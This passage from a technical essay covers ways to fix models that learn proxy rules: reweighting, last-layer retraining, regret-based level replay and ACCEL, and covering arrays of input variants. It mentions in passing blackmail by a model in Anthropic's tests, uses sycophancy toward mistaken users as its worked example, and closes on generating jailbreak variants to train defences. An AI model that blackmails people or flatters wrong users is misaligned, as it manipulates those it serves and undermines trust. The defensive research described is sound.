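One remedy is to stop training before the network fits every training example. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues tested this on a small subset of CelebA, measuring accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group. After full training, accuracy was 79.6% without weights and 79.3% with them. Combining weights with early stopping raised it to 84.9%.

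Another is L2 regularization, a penalty on the size of the parameters. It keeps margins from growing without limit, so a shift of ln *w* continues to matter. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and doesn't penalize large parameters, did not. They object that under L2 regularization the real strength of a weight depends on the size of the penalty, and developers have no principled way to choose the two together.

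Regularization alone doesn't help the rare group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CelebA with an unusually strong L2 penalty. Without extra emphasis on rare groups, accuracy on the worst group was only 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every example does worst on those with the least weight in the training loss. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO, which keeps shifting weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

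They also tried simply sampling every group equally often, and tuned the penalty and stopping point. The table compares their results with those of a different remedy, retraining only the network's last layer. Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset in which negation words are the misleading cue.

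| Source | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues | Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| | Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| | Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Equal sampling greatly improved worst-group accuracy on both image tasks but slightly reduced it on MultiNLI, the only language task that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried. They suspect that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. A fixed weight can therefore be too strong as well as too weak.

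Whether a weight's effect fades also depends on the shape of the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues replaced the exponential tail with one that falls as 1/*m*^α, where *m* is the margin. Weighting an example by *w* then acts like dividing its margin by *w*^(1/α) instead of subtracting ln *w* from it, so the weight still matters however large the margins become. On their CelebA subset, this loss with squared weights reached 82.7% after full training, compared with 78.7% for the standard loss with the same weights.

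The gain for the rarest cases was smaller than these averages suggest. After tuning, accuracy on the worst group was 53.3%, up from 43.1% with the standard loss and ordinary weights. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, although that figure is uncertain because the smallest group had only 33 training images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had already found that discarding common cases works surprisingly well. They kept every image from CelebA's rarest group and an equal number from each of the others, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images had an error of 15.1% on its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best weighted network, and its average error was about the same. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as an extreme form of weighting that gives some examples a weight of zero. The effect of a zero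 weight can't fade as the effect of other weights can, because the network never has to fit the discarded examples.

To reach a 10% share in the earlier example, the developers would keep only 900 of the 99,900 ordinary cases. Discarding the rest would be a serious loss when training a model from scratch, but less so for a patch, because the model has already learned from the ordinary data. Still, 900 cases may be too few to prevent forgetting.

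Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that such balancing works about as well as more elaborate methods. They also found that knowing which group each example belongs to matters more when choosing among trained models than during training. Developers with few distinguishing examples therefore have good reason to hold some back for choosing between models.

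Last-layer retraining relies on the idea that a network following the proxy rule may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds images whose backgrounds always matched the bird. It classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly on the normal test, but about 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the background outweighed the bird features in its predictions.

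Their repair replaces the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, with a new one fitted on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes because the rest of the network stays fixed. Reusing the original training examples works less well, probably because the network already fits them and they provide little information about which features carry over to new cases. The repair lowered average accuracy by about four points on each of the two image tasks and by less than one point on MultiNLI.

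Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to test what group methods change inside a network. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group and group DRO reached 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. The other tasks gave similar results, so group DRO had mostly improved how the last layer used the features rather than the features themselves.

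Waterbirds is an easy case, however, because an image network that had never trained on it reached 88.2% once it had a new last layer. The method can do little when the network hasn't learned the intended feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues found this when the proxy predicted every training label and the intended feature was much harder to learn, as with a handwritten digit placed above a picture of a car or truck.

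They also tried to make a network classify objects by shape instead of texture. Retraining the last layer raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on images without their usual textures raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested last-layer retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). It could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the classifiers remained susceptible to misleading cues.

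### Whether this applies to language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and BERT, and newer work on rare groups often uses the same models. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method on BERT and ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. Developers usually fine-tune large language models for only an epoch or two, which may be too short for the effect of weighting to fade. In Byrd and Lipton's experiment with BERT, this took more than 100 epochs, but people normally fine-tune that model for three or four.

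Measurements on a newer model support the same conclusion. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions and recorded how often its top prediction for the next token matched the training text. It matched 75.7% of the time after one epoch, 78.8% after two, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. After one or two epochs the model was still far from fitting its data, so weighting the examples should still have had an effect.

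Oversampling makes this less reassuring, because the number of epochs is an average over the whole mix. In the earlier example, one pass through 100,000 training slots shows each ordinary case about once and each distinguishing case 100 times. Kopiczko and colleagues found that memorisation depended mainly on repetitions and hardly on dataset size. They didn't mix their repeated examples with others, but a model that sees a hundred examples a hundred times each has probably memorised them well before the end. Further copies then add very little, because the loss on them is already close to zero.

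Fitting the examples early isn't a problem if the model does so by learning the intended rule. A well-pretrained model may learn the rule more easily than it memorises the examples, as RoBERTa-base seemed to. If the intended feature is hard for the model to extract, the model is more likely to memorise.

Recent studies disagree about whether repeating examples helps in general. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed and compared 32 epochs on 1,600 examples with one epoch on 51,200. Repeating the smaller set gave 39% accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions, against 17% for the larger set. But in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that loss on held-out data began to rise after about two epochs on four commercial tasks. Further passes didn't improve the quality of the answers, and the models became worse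 at following general instructions. Fresh examples kept lowering the loss.

The difference may come from what the models had to learn. Kopiczko and colleagues' models finished only 24% of their answers after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning to finish a long solution, which any of the examples could teach. A patch has to teach when a particular answer is correct, so the commercial tasks are probably the better guide, although neither study tested distinguishing examples.

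Researchers have also begun to weight individual tokens during fine-tuning. *PriFT* (2026) gives the general form of the loss for a response with tokens y₁ to y_T:

loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log(probability of yₜ given the prompt and the earlier tokens).

Setting every weight mₜ to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Several recent methods set the weights from the model's own predictions, but *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the reasons for their success "insufficiently understood". It also finds that when these weights change as the model changes, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, training increasingly concentrates on answers to which the model already assigns high probability. That could hinder a patch, because the model often assigns low probability to the correct answer to a distinguishing example.

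*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues instead for shifting effort from prompts the model has mastered to those it still gets wrong. This suits a patch better, since the model already handles most ordinary cases. But it would also give more weight to mislabelled examples, because their loss stays high as long as the model answers them correctly.

Since nobody has measured how many repetitions a patch can use, developers have to test this on their own model. With 100 distinguishing examples, they could hold back 30 and train on the other 70 in separate runs, repeating them 4, 16 and 64 times. If accuracy on the 30 rises with the number of repetitions, the examples had too little weight in the original patch. If the model gets nearly all of the 70 right but many of the 30 wrong, it has memorised the examples and more copies won't help. With only 30 test cases, a difference of 10 points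 between two runs could easily be chance.

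## Training methods that search for rare failures

Reweighting and repetition help only with failures that the developers already have examples of. Some reinforcement learning methods also look for failures while the agent trains. They run the agent on many cases, estimate how badly it does on each, and train it more on the worst ones. In the maze games, agents trained this way learned the intended goal from a much smaller share of distinguishing mazes than agents trained on a fixed mixture needed. But if the estimates are biased, these methods can do worse than training without a search.

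### Regret

An agent's regret on a level (a single maze, for example) is the difference between the best return any policy could expect there and the return the agent can expect:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. Suppose the shortest path to the cheese takes 20 steps. Rewards shrink by 0.1% per step, so the best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is 0.98. If it wandered but reached the cheese after 100 steps, its regret would be only about 0.08.

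If walls cut off the cheese completely, every policy scores 0, so the regret is also 0. A low return, however, can mean either that the mouse failed or that the maze was impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training agents on the levels with the lowest return. In the corner game, for most training mixtures, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the mazes this method stored, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes it drew from. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

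### Replaying and editing levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the method on which most later ones build. It repeats four steps:

1. Decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one.
2. Run the agent on that level and train it on the result.
3. Score the level by how far the agent's predictions of its own return were off, averaged over the steps it took.
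4. Update the replay probabilities, which favour levels with high scores and levels the agent hasn't played for a long time.

The probability of replaying level *i* is

(1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (staleness of *i*) / (total staleness).

The highest-scoring level has rank 1. With β = 1, the second-ranked level gets half the weight of the top one, and a smaller β concentrates replay further on high-scoring levels. Staleness is the number of episodes since the agent last played a level, and it matters because scores become outdated as the agent changes. On Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, the method significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games.

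In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) changed level replay to score levels by estimated regret and to train the agent only on replayed levels, using new levels only for scoring. Training on random levels pulls the agent back towards doing well on common cases. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share *p* of training comes from the levels with the highest regret, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *p*) of the best achievable once neither the agent nor the choice of levels can improve on its own. With *p* = 0.9 the gap is at most 0.2, but with *p* = 0.5 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels raises *p* to 1 and removes the gap.

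*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACCEL, which adds editing to level replay. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few small random changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls. It then runs the agent on the edited level without training and stores that level if its estimated regret is high. This works only if similar levels tend to have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built increasingly complex mazes. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of test mazes designed by people, while agents trained by replay without editing solved under 80%.

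### What low worst-case regret guarantees

Both methods aim for minimax regret, which means they try to minimize the agent's regret on its worst mixture of levels. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows why this should prevent goal misgeneralization. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of levels in the level space, including the one it meets after deployment.

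A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of mazes, and therefore on every single maze, since a mixture can consist of just one. The theorem's bound doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing mazes in training. With ε = 0.01, the mouse can lose at most 0.01 in any maze, whereas a mouse within 0.01 of the best *average* return in training could still lose 0.8 per maze after deployment.

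This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Every situation the agent will meet must belong to the level space, and developers must be able to train on it. The reward must also be correct on distinguishing levels. If it favoured the corner on those levels, a low-regret mouse would go to the corner. If the agent can't see the whole level, the limit rises by the regret that no single policy could avoid. If the search doesn't find the worst mixture, the limit rises in proportion to how far the search falls short.

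The theorem also doesn't establish that training will produce such a policy. A policy that fails badly in a single maze out of a million doesn't qualify, so meeting the condition is much harder than performing well on average.

### Results in the maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared robust replay (the version that learns only from replayed levels) and ACCEL with training on a fixed mixture. They tried two estimates of regret, both of which subtract the agent's recent average return from an estimate of the best return. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. The other uses a solver to calculate the true best return, which is possible only because the games are simple.

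The search trained the agent on distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture, except with the practical estimate in Keys and Chests. In the corner game, a fixed mixture needed about 10% distinguishing mazes, while every search method succeeded with 1% and some with less.

ACCEL with the solver did best, preventing the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes the researchers tried, down to 0.001%. If each round of generation drew 256 new mazes, their settings imply that at the lowest share only about 16 distinguishing mazes came up in a whole training run in the two cheese games. ACCEL's edits could move the walls and the mouse's starting place but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make many distinguishing mazes from an existing one but could not create the first by editing. Robust replay can only return to mazes that have already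 come up, and with the practical estimate it was the least robust combination.

When the share is zero, replay therefore has nothing to amplify. ACCEL could still prevent the failure when the researchers let its edits move the cheese or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. So the permitted edits have to be able to change the feature that separates the two rules. Developers may not yet know which feature that is, so a broad set of edits is safer than one designed around the failures already found.

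The extra dish grids, which made the proxy more conspicuous, hurt training on a fixed mixture but had little effect on the search methods. Some agents trained with these methods did well overall but still kept failing when the cheese was at particular positions.

Searching for failures roughly doubled the training time in the cheese games, from about 40 minutes to 80 on one GPU, because the agent has to play levels that it doesn't learn from. The extra time seems worthwhile, since training longer on a fixed mixture helped much less when distinguishing mazes were very rare.

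### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL worked with the solver, but with the practical estimate it did worse than training on a fixed mixture. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent seldom opens all the chests by chance. Suppose it usually opens one chest and has never opened more. The highest return on record is then about 1 and the estimated regret is close to 0, although the true regret is nearly 2. ACCEL therefore treats the level as mastered and stops training on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's ability to edit levels made matters worse, because it produced more of whichever levels the biased estimate favoured.

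The practical estimate can detect a failure only after the agent has succeeded on that level at least once. Early in training, an agent acts partly at random and sometimes succeeds by luck. A patch starts with a trained agent that may follow the proxy rule almost every time, so lucky successes could be much rarer. Developers can avoid this problem if they can get the best return from another source, such as a solver or an expert's demonstration.

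*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a related weakness in simulated robot navigation. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, ranging from never solved to always solved, and compared the usual estimates of regret with the agent's success rate. The estimates didn't reliably pick out levels that the agent solved only some of the time, and much of the training went to levels it had already mastered. With several robots at once, the leading regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels. Training on regret worked well when the researchers could calculate it exactly, so the problem was in the estimates.

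Their alternative scores each level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%. Training on an even mix of high-scoring and random levels beat the regret-based methods in all four environments they tried. The method could be a poor choice for a patch, though, because a mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate of 0 in most distinguishing mazes, so those mazes score 0, the same as mazes it has mastered. Nobody has tested the method on goal misgeneralization.

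Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested these scores on mazes with a key and a locked door. In a small share of the random mazes, the door blocks the only route to the goal, so the agent must fetch the key first. On test mazes of this kind, replay did extremely poorly with the usual regret scores and poorly with the *p*(1 − *p*) score. It did much better with a new score that measures how far the agent's results fall below the best it predicted along the way. But this score is also zero for any level the agent has never solved.

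Replay became less effective as the training mazes grew from 13 to 21 squares across, because random generation rarely produced a maze that required the key. A trained generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it did considerably better in the larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

The results are more encouraging in simulated car racing. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated tracks, most of which had few sharp bends. Agents trained with robust replay, which picked out the harder tracks, drove significantly better on copies of Formula 1 circuits than agents trained on random tracks. But sharp bends are difficult to drive, whereas a distinguishing case can be easy for an agent with the right goal. The racing result is therefore stronger evidence that searching for hard cases helps in general than that it helps against proxy rules.

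### Hard examples and failure-driven data

In supervised learning, the nearest equivalent is hard-example mining, which trains more on the examples with the highest loss. Group DRO does the same with whole groups of examples. Mislabelled examples cause the same trouble as unsolvable mazes do when training favours low returns. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each example's loss would fix this, as regret does for mazes, but developers rarely know the lowest achievable loss.

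Mining can only choose from existing examples. In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a language model's failures to create new examples. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science benchmarks and collected the questions it got wrong. For each question, they retrieved the 30 most related documents from a large library and had DeepSeek-R1, another language model, use each document to write two questions with answers. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differed, the researchers took a majority vote over further attempts and kept the question as a hard example.

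Retrieval has the same role here as editing in ACCEL, since both rely on there being other failures close to a known one. The table shows how further training on this data affected the researchers' model, with scores in per cent. The averages also include three other mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training data | AIME 2025 (maths) | HMMT 2025 (maths) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Average of six benchmarks |
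|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| 34,000 failure-driven examples | 83.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| The same plus 10,000 earlier examples | 84.8 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| The same plus 30,000 earlier examples | 85.6 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
| 150,000 failure-driven and 150,000 earlier examples | 85.6 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

Xu, Fang and colleagues found that training on failure-driven data alone lowered the score on all six benchmarks. Mixing in a nearly equal amount of earlier data turned the loss into a small gain, but using more than four times as much of both brought no further improvement on average. They had loosened the retrieval threshold to get the larger set, and they suspect that the additional documents were not relevant enough to the original failures.

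In reinforcement learning, data built from failures on science questions raised the score on HMMT, a mathematics competition, from 69.0% in a baseline run to 74.8%. Data built from failures on mathematics questions raised it only to 70.4%. If the method worked mainly by filling the gaps that each failure exposed, the mathematics data should have helped more. Some of the gain probably came from practice on demanding questions in general.

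The researchers also measured success on the benchmarks that had supplied the failures, so the scores can't show whether the repair extends to new kinds of questions. A wrong answer to a hard science question usually reflects missing knowledge or skill rather than a proxy rule. To use the same procedure on a misgeneralization, developers would need to generate examples on which the proxy and the intended rule give different answers. Related questions on which the two rules agree would only reinforce the proxy.

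### Changing only the order

A curriculum can also present the same examples in order from easy to hard. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested this on artificial deduction problems with several families of language models, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With a fixed training budget, easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order. This result doesn't count against prioritized replay or ACCEL, which change how often the agent meets each kind of case. Sorting a patch's examples by difficulty doesn't change the share of distinguishing examples, so developers have little reason to expect it to help much.

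## Covering the variants of a failure

Prioritized replay and ACCEL get new levels from a generator, which determines what can vary. Language-model developers have no generator for all the requests people might send, so they have to choose which variants of a failure to collect or write. Software testers face a similar problem, because a program usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Software testing methods help developers choose a few hundred cases from a very large space, but only within the part of the space that the developers have thought to describe.

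### A table of factors and values

A factor is a feature of the input that can vary between instances of the same failure, and each factor has a list of possible values. Suppose a model tends to agree with users who are wrong. A table for this failure might start with five factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | Plain statement, guess, leading question, appeal to an expert |
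| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili |
| Length of the earlier conversation | None, 1 exchange, 5 exchanges, 20 exchanges |
| Task | Arithmetic, history, medicine, programming |
| Position of the claim | Start of the message, middle, end, attached document |

Choosing one value from each row gives one variant, so this table describes 4⁵ = 1,024 variants. Ten factors with four values each would give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. Training sets of 300 to 2,800 examples, the typical sizes in Chen and colleagues' study of ten failures, would contain less than 0.3% of these.

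The training data for a patch also needs to vary whether the user is right. Otherwise the model could learn to disagree every time. Examples with a correct user should appear with every wording, language and task.

### Covering every pair and triple

Testers often aim for t-way coverage instead of trying every combination. This means that for any *t* factors in the table, every combination of their values appears in at least one case. A set of cases with this property is called a covering array, and software can build small ones. *FairSense* (2025) gives the example of ten factors with two values each, where 12 cases cover every pair of values and a full test would take 1,024.

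Arrays can also leave out impossible combinations. An example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has two factors with three values each and two with two values each. Of the 36 possible combinations, 34 are valid, and nine cases cover every valid pair of values.

So few cases are enough because each one covers many pairs of values at once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so a single case contains 45 pairs of values. With four values per factor, there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values to cover. Ten factors also form 120 triples, which gives 120 × 64 = 7,680 triples of values.

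Even random cases cover these quickly. A random case contains any particular pair of values with probability 1/16, so *n* random cases all miss it with probability (15/16)ⁿ. The expected number of missed pairs is therefore

720 × (15/16)ⁿ,

which falls below one at *n* = 102. For triples the expected number is 7,680 × (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below one at *n* = 569. The table extends the calculation to larger combinations. Its third column is a lower limit, since one case can show only one combination of any given factors, and real arrays are often larger.

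| Factors combined | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on cases | Random cases until fewer than one is missing on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 102 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 569 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | About 2,800 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | About 56,000 |

An average of just under one missing pair still leaves a good chance that at least one is missing. With 149 random cases, that chance is below 5%. A developer can also draw a sample, list the pairs it misses, and write a few more cases to cover them.

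Small combinations are a sensible target for software because failures usually depend on only a few factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For example, a two-factor fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives a maximum of six factors across thousands of failure reports. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but warns that even this can't guarantee finding every fault.

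Researchers who test neural networks have borrowed the method, along with the assumption that most failures involve few factors. *TestifAI* (2026) objects that these tests are designed for diversity and coverage, and do not predict how a model will behave when several changes occur together. Bug counts from ordinary programs are weak evidence on that question, because a network doesn't consist of separate conditions that a programmer wrote. Covering pairs of factors is a reasonable minimum for a patch, but neural networks have no similar body of failure reports to show that it is enough.

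### Why a covered combination may still fail

A combination that appears only once in the patch data may have almost no effect, because a single training example shifts the model's parameters only slightly. In software testing, one case can be enough, because it exposes the fault and a programmer then corrects the code. With 1,000 random cases from the ten-factor table, each pair of values appears about 62 times and each triple about 16 times, but a particular combination of six values appears 0.24 times on average, so most six-value combinations are absent.

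*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a covering array as training data. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. The researchers chose 16 tasks that contained every pair of values exactly once. After training on these, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. Training on all 64 tasks gave 78.6%.

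When only a few tasks were in the training set, the robot did badly on new combinations even though it had seen every object, container and button. It did better on a new task when more of that task's three pairs of elements had appeared together in training. The difference didn't show in the training loss, which stayed near 0.0065 for models trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks, while success on new tasks rose from under 1% to 24% and then 82%.

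Another of their experiments is closer to a patch. They first trained the robot on four of the 64 tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and the same button. The robot learned these well but succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts at the remaining tasks. They then fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the remaining tasks rose to 54.7%. Training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse, so the robot had probably already learned the movements and only needed to learn which ones to make for new instructions.

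After this fine-tuning, the robot had seen every possible combination but still failed almost half the time on the tasks it had seen only once. It also became less reliable on the original four tasks. When fine-tuning used only 16 or 32 demonstrations, the set that covered every pair led to higher success than randomly chosen sets.

Some pairs matter more than others. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Wang, Wu and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many of the 12 pairings of first object and second container those tasks covered. As they included more pairings, the robot succeeded more often on new tasks and put both objects in the same container less often.

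A patch needs the fullest coverage of the factors that determine the correct answer. In the sycophancy example, what the model should do depends on whether the user is right, but usually not on the language of the conversation. If developers can cover only some triples, they should start with those that include the user's correctness.

### What the table leaves out

A covering array doesn't cover factors that are missing from its table. If the developers didn't think to list whether the model has access to tools, and all their examples are plain chats, their data can contain all 720 pairs and still include no case with tools. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this kind of gap caused the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Similarly, a patch for a Go program can cover every known losing board shape and miss one that nobody has found.

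How developers divide a variation into factors also determines which combinations the array is guaranteed to cover, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out in a study of models that answer questions about images. Suppose testers alter both the image and the question, using four types of change at four strengths for each. If they treat the image variant and the question variant as two factors with 16 values each, covering every pair takes 16 × 16 = 256 cases. If they treat type and strength as separate factors, they have four factors with four values each, and 16 cases can cover every pair. The second array is much smaller because it guarantees less coverage, leaving out 240 of the 256 ways to pair a specific image change with a specific question change.

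*M³-Test* also cites evidence that covering more of a network's internal activity doesn't reliably find more defects, and it judges tests by the failures they expose. Developers can apply the same standard to their factor table. If a factor never affects whether the model fails, they can let it vary at random and focus on factors that do.

A model may also fail on values outside the range its training data covers. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators on simple drawings so they could control exactly what the training data contained. One generator learned to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It could draw unseen sizes within that range, but outside it succeeded only up to about 4 pixels above and 2 pixels below. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference.

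An unfamiliar value of one factor can also disrupt others. One model took a size, position, shape and colour as inputs. Requesting a position outside the training range lowered its shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, even though all the requested shapes were familiar. Colour was unaffected. Similarly, after the sycophancy patch, the model might correct users reliably in short conversations but not in conversations longer than any in the patch data.

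Real failures from users help with unlisted factors because they vary in ways nobody planned. A set built entirely from a template holds everything outside the template constant. Some real cases are therefore worth including even when the array already covers every pair, and worth checking for features missing from the table.

### Variety against quantity

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between covering more kinds of examples and collecting more of each kind. Sethi and colleagues tested this with images of four shapes in eight colours. They fixed the training set at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied how many of the 32 shape-colour combinations it included. Including more combinations improved accuracy on those left out of training, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

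The next experiment varied the number of shapes and colours but used about 15,000 images each time. When each shape appeared with two colours on average, accuracy on new combinations was near 40%. With four colours per shape it ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was always 100%.

Variety didn't help with every pair of factors. When the generator had to draw a given number of a given shape, accuracy on new combinations stayed low even after training on 75% of all combinations. The shape was right in only 10% of the images and the count in 46%. In most of the images, touching objects merged into one, which suggests that the generator had trouble drawing separate objects and that training on more combinations wouldn't fix this.

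*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports similar results for image recognition. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations, and adding more data of the same kind did not prevent the drop. Networks generalised only when the training data was sufficiently diverse.

In language tasks, sometimes only a specific kind of variety helps. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small models to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as the object of a sentence. The test used them as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". Accuracy was about 2%, and it stayed there after the researchers added 60% more training sentences with the same structures but different words.

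Adding a different kind of noun phrase helped more. When phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" appeared as both subjects and objects, accuracy on the original test rose from 0% to 32%, although it varied widely between training runs. When the same phrases appeared only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. Moisio and colleagues argue that a model must be trained on different phrases in the same positions before it can treat them as interchangeable. A patch that uses one wording only in English and another only in Spanish may have the same weakness, because nothing in the data connects the two. Including every wording in every language prevents this.

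More variety is not always better when demonstrations are few, however. With a small total number, Wang, Wu and colleagues' robot did better when trained on the 16 selected tasks than on all 64, because it had more demonstrations of each. The advantage shrank as the total grew. Once the data cover the pairs that matter, more examples of those pairs may help more than new combinations.

### Thresholds in task diversity

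Researchers have found that the variety of training problems can have abrupt effects in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They train a network on related problems, such as fitting lines to different sets of points, then test whether it can work out a new problem from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, across several kinds of problem, networks trained on few tasks behave as if they had memorised them, while those trained on more tasks behave as if they had learned a general method.

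For linear problems, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places the switch from memorising to generalising at κ = 1, where κ measures task diversity. Below that value, the model has seen too few tasks and has to memorise them. The threshold remains when the training tasks resemble one another in structured ways, and it doesn't depend on the test tasks.

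*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines how widely tasks are spread, another measure of variety besides their number. Each task corresponds to a direction, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere, and the training tasks all come from a region around one pole. Once this region extended to about 120 degrees from the pole, the network could also solve tasks near the opposite pole, which were absent from training. Since 90 degrees is already half the sphere, the training tasks had to cover most of the space before the network generalised to the rest.

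*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which diverse training tasks let a model generalise to regions with zero probability in training. So variety can sometimes extend a repair beyond the listed values, though it didn't with the image generator's circles. The difference probably arises because the training tasks in these studies share a simple linear structure that extends to every other task.

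These thresholds come from networks that learn a single kind of problem from scratch, so we can't use them to set the number of variants a patch needs. The distinction between the number of examples and their variety still applies. Fifty requests that differ in language, task and length may teach the model more about where the intended rule applies than five hundred paraphrases of one English request.

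### Expanding one example into many

Writing varied examples by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rapid Response* to defend chatbots against jailbreaks. For each of six attack strategies, they gave a language model one successful example and had it make 1,000 attempts at writing variants in the same style about other harmful topics. They then trained several kinds of defence on the results and on harmless requests.

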